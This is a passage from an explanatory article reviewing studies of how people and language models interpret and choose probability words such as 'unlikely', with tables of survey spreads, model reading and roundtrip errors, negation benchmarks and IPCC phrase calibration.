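The largest survey, an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people, found much less of a difference. Kucharski describes it in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* and explains that it was set up because the biggest open dataset available had just over a hundred people in it. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the raw answers and found standard deviations of 10.3 for "likely" and 11.3 for "unlikely". The middle 80% of answers span 25 points for both words, from 60% to 85% for "likely" and from 5% to 30% for "unlikely".

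The next table compares the three studies. The precision figures are calculations from the published averages and standard deviations, not results that the researchers reported. They come from rearranging the formula for the variance:

precision = m(1 − m) / variance − 1,

where m is the average answer as a fraction of one. The social media survey's figures use medians in place of averages and treat the "±" figures as standard deviations, so they are rougher.

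| Study | "Likely" (standard deviation) | "Unlikely" (standard deviation) | Precision, "likely" | Precision, "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sentences | 73% (13.0) | 29% (20.7) | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Social media survey | 70% (11.3) | 20% (15.0) | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| Online quiz | 72.6% (10.3) | 19.0% (11.3) | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Precision is lower for "unlikely" in all three studies. In the quiz, this is mostly because the answers for "unlikely" are not more tightly bunched than those for "likely", although they should be, since 19% is closer to the end of the scale than 72.6%. Someone writing a warning may care more about the standard deviation, which shows how many points a typical reader is from the average. By that measure, the quiz takers disagreed only slightly more about "unlikely" than about "likely".

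The quiz takers may be unusually good at putting numbers on these phrases. Thimons notes that they were highly educated and mostly native English speakers. They had also just compared pairs of phrases to decide which conveyed a higher probability, and this may have made them more careful with their numbers.

### Is "unlikely" also read as less extreme?

Smithson and colleagues found that readers' estimates for negative phrases were more scattered and also closer to 50%. The second finding hasn't held up as well. Wintle and colleagues looked for it and didn't find it, and in the quiz "unlikely" was 31 points from 50%, compared with 23 for "likely".

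Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, found much the same in Dutch. They asked 881 people about phrases in everyday sentences, such as one about whether a hotel is fully booked. The Dutch word for "likely" averaged 75% and the word for "unlikely" averaged 16%, a total of 91%. The total was 90% in a 1967 English study that they cite. Adding "very" to the Dutch words brought the total to 97%, closer to the 100% expected of exact opposites.

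Willems and colleagues also added up each person's two answers, so one person's gap couldn't cancel out another's. For "likely" and "unlikely", many people's totals fell somewhat short of 100. They published curves of the answers but no standard deviations, so their results are better evidence of whether people use the words as opposites than of which word people agree on more.

The climate sentences seem to be the exception. When Smithson and colleagues compared the sentence about heat waves with its double-negative counterpart, readers' two best estimates added up to 112 on average. Wintle and colleagues mention another study by Budescu's group in which readers of IPCC sentences barely distinguished "unlikely" from "likely", taking them to mean 44% and 54%. Budescu (2016) reports that in a later replication, readers in every sample interpreted the IPCC's statements as much closer to 50%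 than the IPCC intended. Readers may find these sentences hard and so answer near the middle of the scale.

In a meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) combined 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018 and calculated overall averages for 35 phrases. They didn't test whether people disagree more about negative phrases, and their method isn't suited to testing it. When a study didn't report a standard deviation, they filled in the average from other studies of the same phrase. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies' averages also differed by more than chance would explain, which could reflect differences in context, language or participants. The analysis includes 18 sets of results for "likely" and 14 for "unlikely", so someone could go back to the original papers and compare the spreads.

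### People who answer backwards

Some of the disagreement about low-probability phrases may come from people reversing their answers by mistake. A person might misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", or enter 95% to mean they are 95% sure the event won't happen. Such mistakes probably affect negative phrases more, since it's easier to miss an "un-" than to see one that isn't there.

In *CAPphrase*, the page that accompanies the quiz data, Kucharski removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average before analysing the data, to catch mistakes such as misreading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Thimons's figures include the answers Kucharski removed.

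A few mistaken high answers can greatly increase the spread. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the middle half of the answers for "highly unlikely" ran only from 5% to 10%, yet Sileo and Moens list a spread of 17.3 points. If nearly everyone answered close to 6%, four or five people out of 123 answering 95% would produce that spread. In the quiz, the standard deviation for "highly unlikely" was 12.4. If one person in a hundred answered 90% by mistake, the standard deviation for everyone else was about 9.4.

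Backward answers could explain even the large difference that Wintle and colleagues found. Suppose 92% of their participants gave answers for "unlikely" that averaged 24%, with the same standard deviation as the answers for "likely", and the other 8% answered 85%. The overall average would be 29% and the standard deviation 20.7, as reported. Nothing shows that this happened, but when participants saw the phrases without sentences, their average for "unlikely" was 22%, close to the 24% in this example.

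The explanation works less well for Fagen-Ulmschneider's comparison of "likely" and "unlikely". The middle half of the answers covered a range twice as wide for "unlikely" as for "likely", and a few people answering backwards would hardly change that.

It's also not obvious that these answers should be thrown out. Confusing the two ends of a slider is a mistake that wouldn't happen outside an experiment, but someone who misses the "un-" in "unlikely to cause harm" could do the same with a real warning and believe the opposite of what it says.

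### "Unlikely" compared with "a small possibility"

Everything so far compares "unlikely" with "likely", which differ in both direction and probability. The climate experiments that Juanchich and colleagues published in 2025 allow a better comparison, because they included positive phrases for similarly small probabilities. The researchers weren't studying disagreement, but they published the averages and standard deviations needed to calculate precision:

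| Experiment | Phrase | Average | Standard deviation | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely | 18.68% | 13.25 | 7.7 |
| 1 | The likelihood is low | 17.70% | 10.94 | 11.2 |
| 1 | A small probability | 15.07% | 8.17 | 18.2 |
| 1 | A small possibility | 15.27% | 9.26 | 14.1 |
| 2 | Unlikely | 23.88% | 17.06 | 5.2 |
| 2 | A small possibility | 19.43% | 14.96 | 6.0 |

In the first experiment, people agreed considerably more about both positive phrases than about "unlikely". The precision for "a small possibility" was 1.8 times as high as for "unlikely". In the second experiment it was only about 1.15 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

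The second experiment deserves more weight because about 240 people judged each phrase, compared with about 75 in the first. The precision for "a small possibility" fell from 14.1 to 6.0 between the experiments, a bigger change than its difference from "unlikely" in either experiment. So replacing "unlikely" with "a small possibility" might make readers agree more, but these figures don't show that it reliably does.

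### Why would people agree less about "unlikely"?

One possible reason is that "unlikely" contains a negation. Readers have to reverse the meaning of "likely", and they may do this differently or not at all. This fits the first climate experiment, in which "the likelihood is low" had higher precision than "unlikely", even though both phrases draw attention to the event not happening.

The quiz offers another test because it included several phrases for small probabilities. These figures are again calculated from Thimons's table:

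| Phrase | Average | Standard deviation | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little chance | 11.7% | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| Chances are slight | 13.0% | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Improbable | 13.4% | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Remote chance | 8.7% | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| Highly unlikely | 9.2% | 12.4 | 4.4 |

The two phrases with a negative prefix, "improbable" and "highly unlikely", are among those people agree about least, but so is "remote chance". People agree most about "little chance", although it seems to point away from the event as much as "unlikely" does. If pointing away from the event were the main cause of the disagreement, agreement about "little chance" should have been low.

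Negation doesn't always make people disagree, however. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the middle half of the answers spanned 15 percentage points for both "probably" and "probably not". Willems and colleagues found that Dutch speakers agreed closely that "impossible" means about 0%, while their answers for "possible" ranged from about 20% to 70%. But they disagreed more about "uncertain" than about "certain". This may be because "uncertain" isn't really the opposite of "certain", since an event can be uncertain without being improbable.

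Another explanation, that people have had less practice with "unlikely" because they see it less often, seems weak. Juanchich and colleagues found that the IPCC's sixth climate report used "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely", but most people who take part in these experiments have probably read very little of the IPCC's work, and "unlikely" is common elsewhere. "Chances are slight" must be much rarer in everyday English, yet people agreed more about it in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, where the middle half of the answers spanned only 10 points, compared with 20 for "unlikely".

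Wintle and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may lie in judging things that don't happen. We notice when someone says rain is likely and it rains, but there is nothing to notice when someone says rain is unlikely and the day stays dry, so we have fewer chances to learn how often "unlikely" events occur.

If that were the main reason, any phrase for a small probability should cause the same trouble, whether or not it contains a negation. The second climate experiment fits this, since "a small possibility" did hardly better than "unlikely". The quiz fits less well, because the precision for "little chance" was close to the 15.8 for "very good chance", so people can agree about as well on a small probability as on a large one. Experience with probabilities doesn't seem to help much. The 226 people in the Dutch study who regularly worked with statistics disagreed about as much as everyone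 else, though doing statistics is different from keeping track of which forecasts came true.

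## Do language models read "unlikely" as people do?

Language models rank "unlikely" and other probability words in the same order as people do and usually assign them similar probabilities, though the models' numbers tend to be somewhat higher. There is only weak evidence that this tendency is stronger for negative words than for positive ones.

In the most direct test, Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked them to estimate the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen. Answers had to be whole numbers from 0 to 100. The prompt explained both ends of the scale at some length, because some models in early trials had treated higher numbers as less likely. Each model answered ten times for each word. The researchers then repeated the test with a second prompt that also asked for a short explanation.

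They compared the answers with human norms that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz published in 1990, which combine the results of 20 earlier studies. On average, the models followed these norms closely, and they matched them almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The human average for "possible" is a poor guide because some people take the word to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%.

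### Is the shift larger for negative words?

Petridis and colleagues found that models assigned higher probabilities than people did to both negative and positive words, and both shifts were statistically significant (p < .01 for each). These results don't establish that models have a particular problem with words like "unlikely", although the abstract could suggest this when it reports "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions".

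Petridis and colleagues tested whether negative words shift more than positive ones. "Unlikely" and "improbable" moved 2.1 percentage points further on average than "likely" and "probable" (p = .05). If models treated both kinds of word alike, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 20. The median difference was only 0.9 points, and a rank-based test, which limits the influence of a few extreme models, gave p = .067. The difference was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The researchers call the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established", which is a fairer description than the one in their abstract.

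The mean is more than twice the median, so a few models probably account for much of the difference. Two small models, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, were furthest from the human norms for "unlikely" and "improbable". If they also account for much of the extra shift, we can infer little from it about the larger models that most people use.

The p-values may also be too low. The tests treat the 19 models as separate evidence, but OpenAI made 11 of them, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Models from one company may share training data and methods, so similar answers from five of them are weaker evidence than similar answers from five unrelated models. On the other hand, Petridis and colleagues point out that 19 models are too few to detect a small or moderate difference reliably. The tests could easily miss a real asymmetry of a point or two.

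### Do "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 100?

Petridis and colleagues also calculated the complementarity gap for each pair of opposites, where zero means the two averages add up to 100. The last column of this table is the models' gap minus the human gap. It shows how much higher the models' two averages are, in total, than the human averages.

| Pair | Gap, models | Gap, people | Total upward shift (calculated) |
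|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 | 1.9 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 | 2.7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 | 7.3 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 | 10.7 |

So the models treat "likely" and "unlikely" more like exact opposites than people do, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

The gap combines both words, so it could shrink from −15 for people to about −4 for models if models read "unlikely" 11 points higher than people do, "likely" 11 points higher, or both somewhat higher. The smaller gap is therefore no evidence that models treat negative words specially.

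It does rule out the simple explanation that models read every word as milder than people do. In that case "unlikely" would move up toward 50% and "likely" down toward it. If the two moved by the same amount, the total would stay at 85 and the gap at −15.

The four words in the last two rows of the table moved up by about 4.5 points each on average. If the negative words moved 2.1 points further than the positive ones, as in the earlier result, the shifts were roughly 5.5 points for "unlikely" and "improbable" and 3.4 points for "likely" and "probable". Most of the shift for the negative words therefore also occurred for the positive ones.

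These are averages over models that differ a good deal. For "unlikely" and "likely", the standard deviation of the gap across models was 5.4 points, which is larger than the average gap. Some models probably have a gap close to the human one, while others may have none.

### Compared with which people?

The size of the upward shift also depends on which people the models are compared with. The models' values for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 95.7, compared with 85 in the Mosteller and Youtz norms and 91.6 in the large online quiz. The models' total is therefore 10.7 points above the norms but only about 4 points above the quiz, an average of about 2 points per word.

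The answer depends on which group of people the models are compared with. The medians in the social media survey add up to 90, while the averages from the experiment with US intelligence sentences add up to 102. The models' total is lower than the total from that experiment.

Petridis and colleagues conclude that people will tend to underestimate the probability a model is expressing when it writes "unlikely". This assumes that today's readers interpret the word as people did in the older studies behind the paper's norms, though the researchers acknowledge that interpretations may have changed since then. It also assumes that models use the word the same way when they write it as when they interpret it, which this test didn't examine.

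The test is also limited because all four of its low-probability expressions ("impossible", "very unlikely", "improbable" and "unlikely") are negative, as are those on the IPCC's scale. A positive phrase such as "a small possibility" would have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the number.

### Asking models to explain themselves

A model's extra shift for negative words tended to be smaller when it had to give an explanation. The gap between negative and positive words shrank in 13 of the 19 models (p = .006). This evidence is stronger than that for the asymmetry itself, because comparing each model with itself removes many of the differences between models.

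The count alone isn't strong evidence, since a fair coin tossed 19 times gives 13 or more heads about one time in 12. The p-value is lower because the test also accounts for how much each gap changed, and the larger changes were mostly reductions.

It's less clear that asking for an explanation helped. The second prompt also told models to phrase the probability as the chance that the event *does* happen. That instruction directs attention to the event, much as a positive phrase does in people, and could have reduced the gap by itself. The prompt also listed the number before the reason, so a model that followed this order would have answered before explaining. A third prompt that kept the phrasing instruction but didn't ask for a reason could show whether the instruction alone reduces the gap.

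Requiring an explanation sometimes made the models' answers worse. When GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, had to explain its number for "impossible", some of its answers were correctly near zero. Others were 50%, with the explanation that it had no further context, and at least one was 90% because the model had reversed the scale. Some people in the studies of human readers may also have reversed it. In one run, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

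Explanations made several of the larger models' answers for "possible" vary more. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched between the different meanings people give the word, but ten answers per model were too few to test this.

### Do models vary more on "unlikely"?

The better-supported difference between how people read "likely" and "unlikely" is that their answers vary more for "unlikely". Petridis and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied from run to run, but didn't test whether the answers varied more for negative words such as "unlikely".

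There may not be much variation to compare, because several of the larger models gave almost the same number every time for nearly every word. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, also found that most models' answers varied much less than those of a group of people. They mostly used a setting that makes a model choose its most probable answer, which reduces variation, but GPT-4's answers didn't become more varied when they changed the setting.

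Asking one model the same question many times is a poor substitute for asking many people. It might be better to treat each model as one reader and measure how much the models disagree. Asking models for explanations increased the differences between them, even though it usually made each model more consistent. Someone who relies on a single model could therefore keep getting the same number for "unlikely" without learning that another model would give a different one.

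### GPT-4 and the direction of the difference

An earlier test found larger differences between a model and people. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put the 17 phrases from the social media survey into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us." They asked several models for the probability of each event and compared the answers with those of the 123 people in the survey. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 10 points for "unlikely" and 15 points for "likely". The medians were the same for "highly likely" and "almost certain".

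These figures are absolute differences, so they don't show whether GPT-4's answers were higher or lower than people's. The statistical test does show that GPT-4 differed from people in the same direction for "likely" and "unlikely". It compares each of the 123 human answers with each of GPT-4's 15 answers, 1,845 pairs in all, and counts the pairs in which one side is higher, with ties counting as half. If people and GPT-4 had answered alike, the count would have been about 922, or half the pairs. It was well below that for both words, at 407.5 for "likely" and 468 for "unlikely".

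Ballon, in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, a news article from the institute where the study was done, reports that GPT-4 read "likely" as more probable than people did. If Tang and colleagues always counted in the same direction, GPT-4 should also have read "unlikely" as more probable than people did. They describe their statistic as the smaller of the two possible counts, which would hide the direction. But some of the values they report are larger than half the total of the two counts, so they can't have calculated it that way.

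The survey's medians were 20% for "unlikely" and 70% for "likely", so GPT-4's would be about 30% and 85%. This upward shift made "unlikely" less extreme and "likely" more extreme. It was larger for "likely", the opposite of the pattern Petridis and colleagues tentatively found. The shift was not limited to words with a negative prefix, since GPT-4's median for "little chance" also differed from the human median by 10 points, apparently in the same direction.

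A 10-point difference is not huge by human standards, because people in the survey differed from one another by more. According to Belem and colleagues, a separate study by Maloney and colleagues found that GPT-4 differed from people by about as much as people differ from one another, or less.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-4 either. The people in the survey put numbers on the phrases alone, whereas the model saw them in sentences and had to give its own estimate of the event's probability. Many of the sentences describe things that usually happen, such as a museum getting crowded at weekends or a mountain trail having breathtaking views at dawn. A sensible listener who is told that such an event is unlikely may put its probability higher than the speaker did, so part of the upward shift could come from what the sentences describe.

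Press coverage has made the result look simpler than it is. The headline of *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) states that chatbots mean 80% when they say "likely" while humans hear 65%, but the article gives these numbers as an example of what a model "might" do. The word test also measured how models interpret "likely" in someone else's sentence, which may differ from what they mean when they write it.

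A table comparing GPT-4o with people in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* is even easier to misread. It lists "very likely" as 36% for the model and 85% for people, and "likely" as 0% and 66%. The researchers got the model's figures by having it answer science questions using such words, not by asking it what the words mean. They then calculated which number for each word best predicted whether its answers were correct, so the results concern how well the model's stated confidence tracked its accuracy. The researchers note that the figures can be unstable for words the model rarely used, and the table doesn't include "unlikely".

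### When the model has its own opinion

Belem and colleagues tried to separate what a speaker means by a word from what the reader believes. They wrote sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable *Sonia* thinks the rain is. One set of sentences was about things the reader couldn't know, such as whether somebody's boss has two pets. They collected answers from 94 people and ten models for 14 expressions.

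The researchers scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number for that expression. An average person scored 17.6, and always choosing the most popular answer would score 27.6. GPT-4 scored 24.4 and Google's Gemini 25.4. Seven of the ten models matched the group's answers significantly better than the average person did. Only two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not give higher numbers to expressions of greater certainty.

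The researchers then replaced the unknowable statements with true and false ones from a trivia quiz. A speaker who calls something "likely" should mean the same thing whether or not the reader knows it is true. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference.

The effect was much larger for "possible", where it reached 49.5 points, than for "uncertain". It also appeared with 400 further statements based on school science questions, where the difference ranged from about 6 to 17 points in the nine models that showed it.

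Belem and colleagues also showed the problem in headlines written by ChatGPT. They gave it two passages with the same structure, each saying that scientists believed something was "probable". One was about human activity causing climate change, and the other was about early vaccination increasing the chance of autism. In its headline for the first, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" human activity is the main driver, but in its headline for the second it mentioned only a "possible link".

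The task was to report what the scientists believed, but a reader of these headlines couldn't tell that both groups had expressed the same degree of certainty. Many people would still prefer the second headline to a more faithful one, because the claim about vaccines is false. If the effect extends to warnings, a model summarising a report that calls a drug "unlikely to cause harm" might make the risk sound smaller if it already rates the drug as safe, and larger if it doesn't.

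All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed, but it still matters for interpreting later tests. Petridis and colleagues avoided the problem by giving models a word with no statement attached, whereas real forecasts always attach the word to a statement. A model could interpret "unlikely" normally in isolation but misread it in a sentence about vaccines.

### "Not" is harder than "un-"

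Like a person, a model could miss the negation in "unlikely to cause harm". The models in the word test didn't usually do this, since they ranked "unlikely" below "possible". But even recent models make surprising mistakes in broader tests of negation.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly. A model that had answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain would then have to name something that is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than any OpenAI model in the word test, changed its answer in only 48% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 60%. In the remaining cases, they repeated their original answer, which was now wrong.

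The open models that Yoon and colleagues examined more closely repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Internally, the negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a favourite alternative, such as "Paris". If the original answer had too much support, the model still gave it. People seem instead to recall what is true first, then use it to decide what to exclude.

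Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are slightly more optimistic in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They found that open models have internal components that handle negation correctly, but that shortcuts in later stages of processing override them. When they disabled the components responsible for the shortcuts, the models answered negated questions much more accurately. They also found that two small models could build a meaning for the whole negated phrase rather than only suppress the negated word, so that "not gas" pointed toward liquids and solids.

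These studies didn't use probability words. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, came closer by testing 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on simple inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". In a typical question, the model is told that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is probable that Savir will be there. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. Across all the inferences, models answered 71% of the questions correctly when asked "Is it probable that ...?" and 57% when asked "Is it not probable that ...?"

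The form of the negation mattered even more:

| Model | Correct with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Correct with "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63% | 30% |
| All 29 models | 52% | 34% |

Part of this difference probably comes from the English language. "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" can sound like an invitation to agree, and many people would answer "yes" to it when they think he will. Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of the questions with a prefix and 66% of those with "not", which fits this explanation. Hasan and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell how much worse the models are than people. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and models might do better with it.

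"Unlikely" resembles "incorrect" more than "not correct", because its negation is a prefix. It is also a common word, so a model may have learned its meaning from the many sentences that contain it, without having to reverse the meaning of "likely" each time. This would explain how a model can give a sensible number for "unlikely" and still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. If so, models are more likely to misread "unlikely" when it is combined with a second negation, as in "it is not unlikely that this will cause harm" or "this is unlikely not to be harmful". Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on one inference with two negations, that if Savir is probably coming, then it is not probable that he won't come. The models got it right 58% of the time.

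## Do language models choose low-likelihood words consistently?

The strongest models usually pick the same word for the same probability, and when they turn that word back into a number, the number is close to the original. Some smaller models do little better than guessing. The studies that tested this report only combined results for the whole probability scale, so we don't know whether models are less reliable when they write "unlikely" than when they write "likely".

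Writing needs to be tested separately from reading because a model could be good at one and bad at the other. In the reading tests, models converted a word into a number, but a chatbot that warns a patient has to choose a word for an estimate.

### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues tested both directions with what they call a roundtrip. They gave a model a number, such as 15, and asked for the word or short phrase that best describes that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 15 became "unlikely" and "unlikely" became 20, the error was 5 points. They drew 30 random numbers between 0 and 100, repeated each roundtrip five times, and averaged the 150 errors for each model.

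A model that ignored the original number and always ended up at 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average, so a useful model has to do better than that. No model can be expected to reach zero, however, because each one answers with a limited set of numbers. Suppose a model only ever gives k different answers. At best, these sit in the middle of k equal segments of the scale, each 100/k points wide. A random number is then a quarter of a segment away from the nearest answer on average, so the lowest possible error is

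floor = (100/k) / 4 = 25/k.

A model with only four answers, for example, can't get its average error below 6.25 points. These are the results for some of the 19 models:

| Model | Average error | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.49 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.02 | 2.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.63 | 1.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.02 | 1.79 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.69 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.77 | 2.50 |
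| Mistral 7B | 27.01 | 3.12 |
| Llama3 8B | 27.71 | 2.08 |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. Four small models (the last three in the table and Qwen 14B) had errors above 25, the expected error from ignoring the question and always answering 50. They may be no worse than that strategy, though, because with only 30 random numbers its error would typically fall between about 22 and 28.

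Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's final answers among the original numbers 5,000 times, to see how often chance would match the model's accuracy. For Mistral 7B, about one shuffle in ten did as well as the real answers, so there is little evidence that its answers depended on the numbers. GPT-5.4 nano did clearly better than its shuffled answers despite its large error. This can happen when a model usually follows the number but sometimes makes huge mistakes, such as reversing the scale, which GPT-5.4 nano also did in the reading test.

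The models were often more consistent when turning a number into a phrase than when turning the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.4 almost always picked the same phrase for a given number. GPT-5.4 nano averaged only about one and a half different phrases in five tries, and its trouble came mostly from converting the phrase back. Gemma4 8B used about three different phrases in five tries.

An average error of 4.5 points is small for a probability near 50%, but an error that size could make a 5% risk look nearly twice as large. The published results don't show how large the errors are for low probabilities, or whether negative words cause more of them than positive ones. Petridis and colleagues could check this by comparing numbers below 50 with numbers above it in the answers they collected.

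The roundtrip also compares a model only with itself. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 45% and read it back as 45% would have no roundtrip error but would mislead almost all readers.

### Choosing from the IPCC's list

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models choose suitable words for somebody else's forecasts. They simulated 100 forecasts, with probabilities from 5% to 95% and varying amounts of uncertainty. Each forecast was a list of 100 numbers scattered around the probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The models had to summarise each list with one of seven phrases used by the IPCC, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

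The forecasts came in six settings: floods, cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. Each model received every forecast ten times in each setting, at each of ten levels of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are.

The researchers scored consistency as the share of repeated answers that matched one another. Their calibration score measures whether higher probabilities got stronger phrases:

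score = (share of pairs in the right order) × log(number of phrases used) / log(7)

The pairs are pairs of forecasts that received different phrases, and the last part penalises models that leave some of the seven phrases unused.

| Model | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
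| Llama3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for a given level of probability. Most of the other models were much less consistent, but they are small, and several are old. Consistency alone means little, because a model can be very consistent by giving nearly every forecast the same phrase, as DeepSeek R1 7B did.

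The calibration score is also easy to misread. It depends on the order of the phrases and on how many the model uses, so a model could call a 40% risk "very unlikely" and still score well if it used phrases that express higher likelihood for higher risks. The score also drops sharply when a model uses few phrases. By the formula, a model that used three phrases in perfect order would score only 0.56, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini.

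Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared each forecast's probability with the midpoint of the IPCC's published range for the phrase the model chose. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, close to the error of about 6 points that would result from applying the IPCC's table perfectly. Seven other models had average errors of 24 to 41 points. Even the best of these seven did barely better than always answering "about as likely as not", whatever the forecast, which would give an error of about 25 points.

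Telling the models each forecast's probability outright didn't improve their scores, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the probability from 100 scattered numbers. The setting changed most models' scores but barely affected GPT-5.4's. Scores in high-stakes settings, such as the allergic reaction, weren't consistently better or worse than scores in restaurant settings.

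The paper charts which phrases each model chose, but its scores combine all seven phrases, so they don't show whether models handle the three low-likelihood phrases worse than the three high-likelihood ones. Five of the nine models left at least one of the seven phrases unused.

### Does a model's "unlikely" understate the risk?

Petridis and colleagues expect models' warnings to be too reassuring, because models interpret "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since they report that all nine models tended to overstate likelihood.

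The second result is weaker than it sounds. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues base it on the average signed error, where the sign shows whether a phrase was too high or too low. They don't give the formula, but they interpret negative values as overstatement, so the error must be the forecast's probability minus the phrase's midpoint. The forecasts were spread evenly from 5% to 95% and averaged 50%, so a negative average error only means that the phrases a model chose had an average midpoint above 50%.

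The average signed error doesn't show how models describe small risks. A model that answered "likely" every time would get an error of about −33 points, but a model that described every small risk correctly and exaggerated only the large ones would also get a negative error, though a smaller one. GPT-5.4's average was only −1 point, which is too close to zero to suggest an overall tendency to overstate risks.

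The prediction by Petridis and colleagues holds only if models write words the way they read them. Here is an invented example of two models that both read "unlikely" as 25%, for an audience that reads it as 20%:

| | Risk the model estimates | Word it writes | Risk readers understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | Unlikely | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | Unlikely | 20% |

Model A understates the risk and model B overstates it. A reading test doesn't distinguish them, because both models assign 25% to "unlikely". A roundtrip test, which converts a probability into a word and back, does distinguish them, because model A starts and ends at 25%, while model B starts at 10% and ends at 25%.

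In the reading test, the models' numbers for "unlikely", "improbable", "likely" and "probable" averaged about 4.5 points higher than people's. GPT-5.5's average roundtrip error was also about 4.5 points, and every other model's was larger. So the way models choose these words differs from the way they read them by at least as much as the shift that is supposed to make warnings too reassuring. Some of this difference comes from rounding or chance and could cancel out over many warnings. We can't tell how much, because the published errors don't show whether the models' numbers came back too high or too low.

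Even a model that is perfectly consistent in how it chooses and interprets these words could understate or overstate risks, because each word covers a range of probabilities. Suppose a model writes "unlikely" for anything from 15% to 35% and interprets it as 25%, while its readers take it to mean 20%. The model will understate risks by 5 percentage points on average if they are spread evenly over that range, but it will usually overstate them if nearly all are close to 15%.

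The range could be much wider than that. A model that follows the IPCC's definition could call a 2% risk "unlikely", and readers who take the word to mean 20% would think the risk was ten times as high.

Readers don't follow the IPCC's table, so having models follow it more carefully wouldn't remove the problem. A model that called a 5% risk "very unlikely" would be right by the table, but readers take that phrase to mean about 12% on average. If it called a 30% risk "unlikely", readers would understand about 20%. GPT-5.4 comes close to following the table, so its phrases would probably make very small risks sound larger than they are and risks of around 30% sound smaller. A warning about a rare side effect seems at least as likely to alarm readers too much as to falsely reassure them.

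### Do the words for opposite events fit together?

A writer who says a measurement is unlikely to be below 99 should be willing to say it is likely to be above 99. Tang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 is consistent in this way. They gave it 20 heights, test scores or sound measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one, choosing from "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not". Some versions of the test offered only "likely", "maybe" and "unlikely".

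They scored the answers from 360 such questions in four ways:

- Pair-wise consistency: whether the model used mirror terms for opposite events, such as "unlikely" for below 99 and "likely" for above 99.
- Monotonicity consistency: whether the words moved in the right direction, or at least not in the wrong one, as the event became more or less probable.
- Empirical consistency: whether the word matched the actual share of the 20 numbers, using ranges from a survey of people.
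- Empirical monotonicity consistency: whether the word changed when that share called for a different word, and stayed the same when it didn't.

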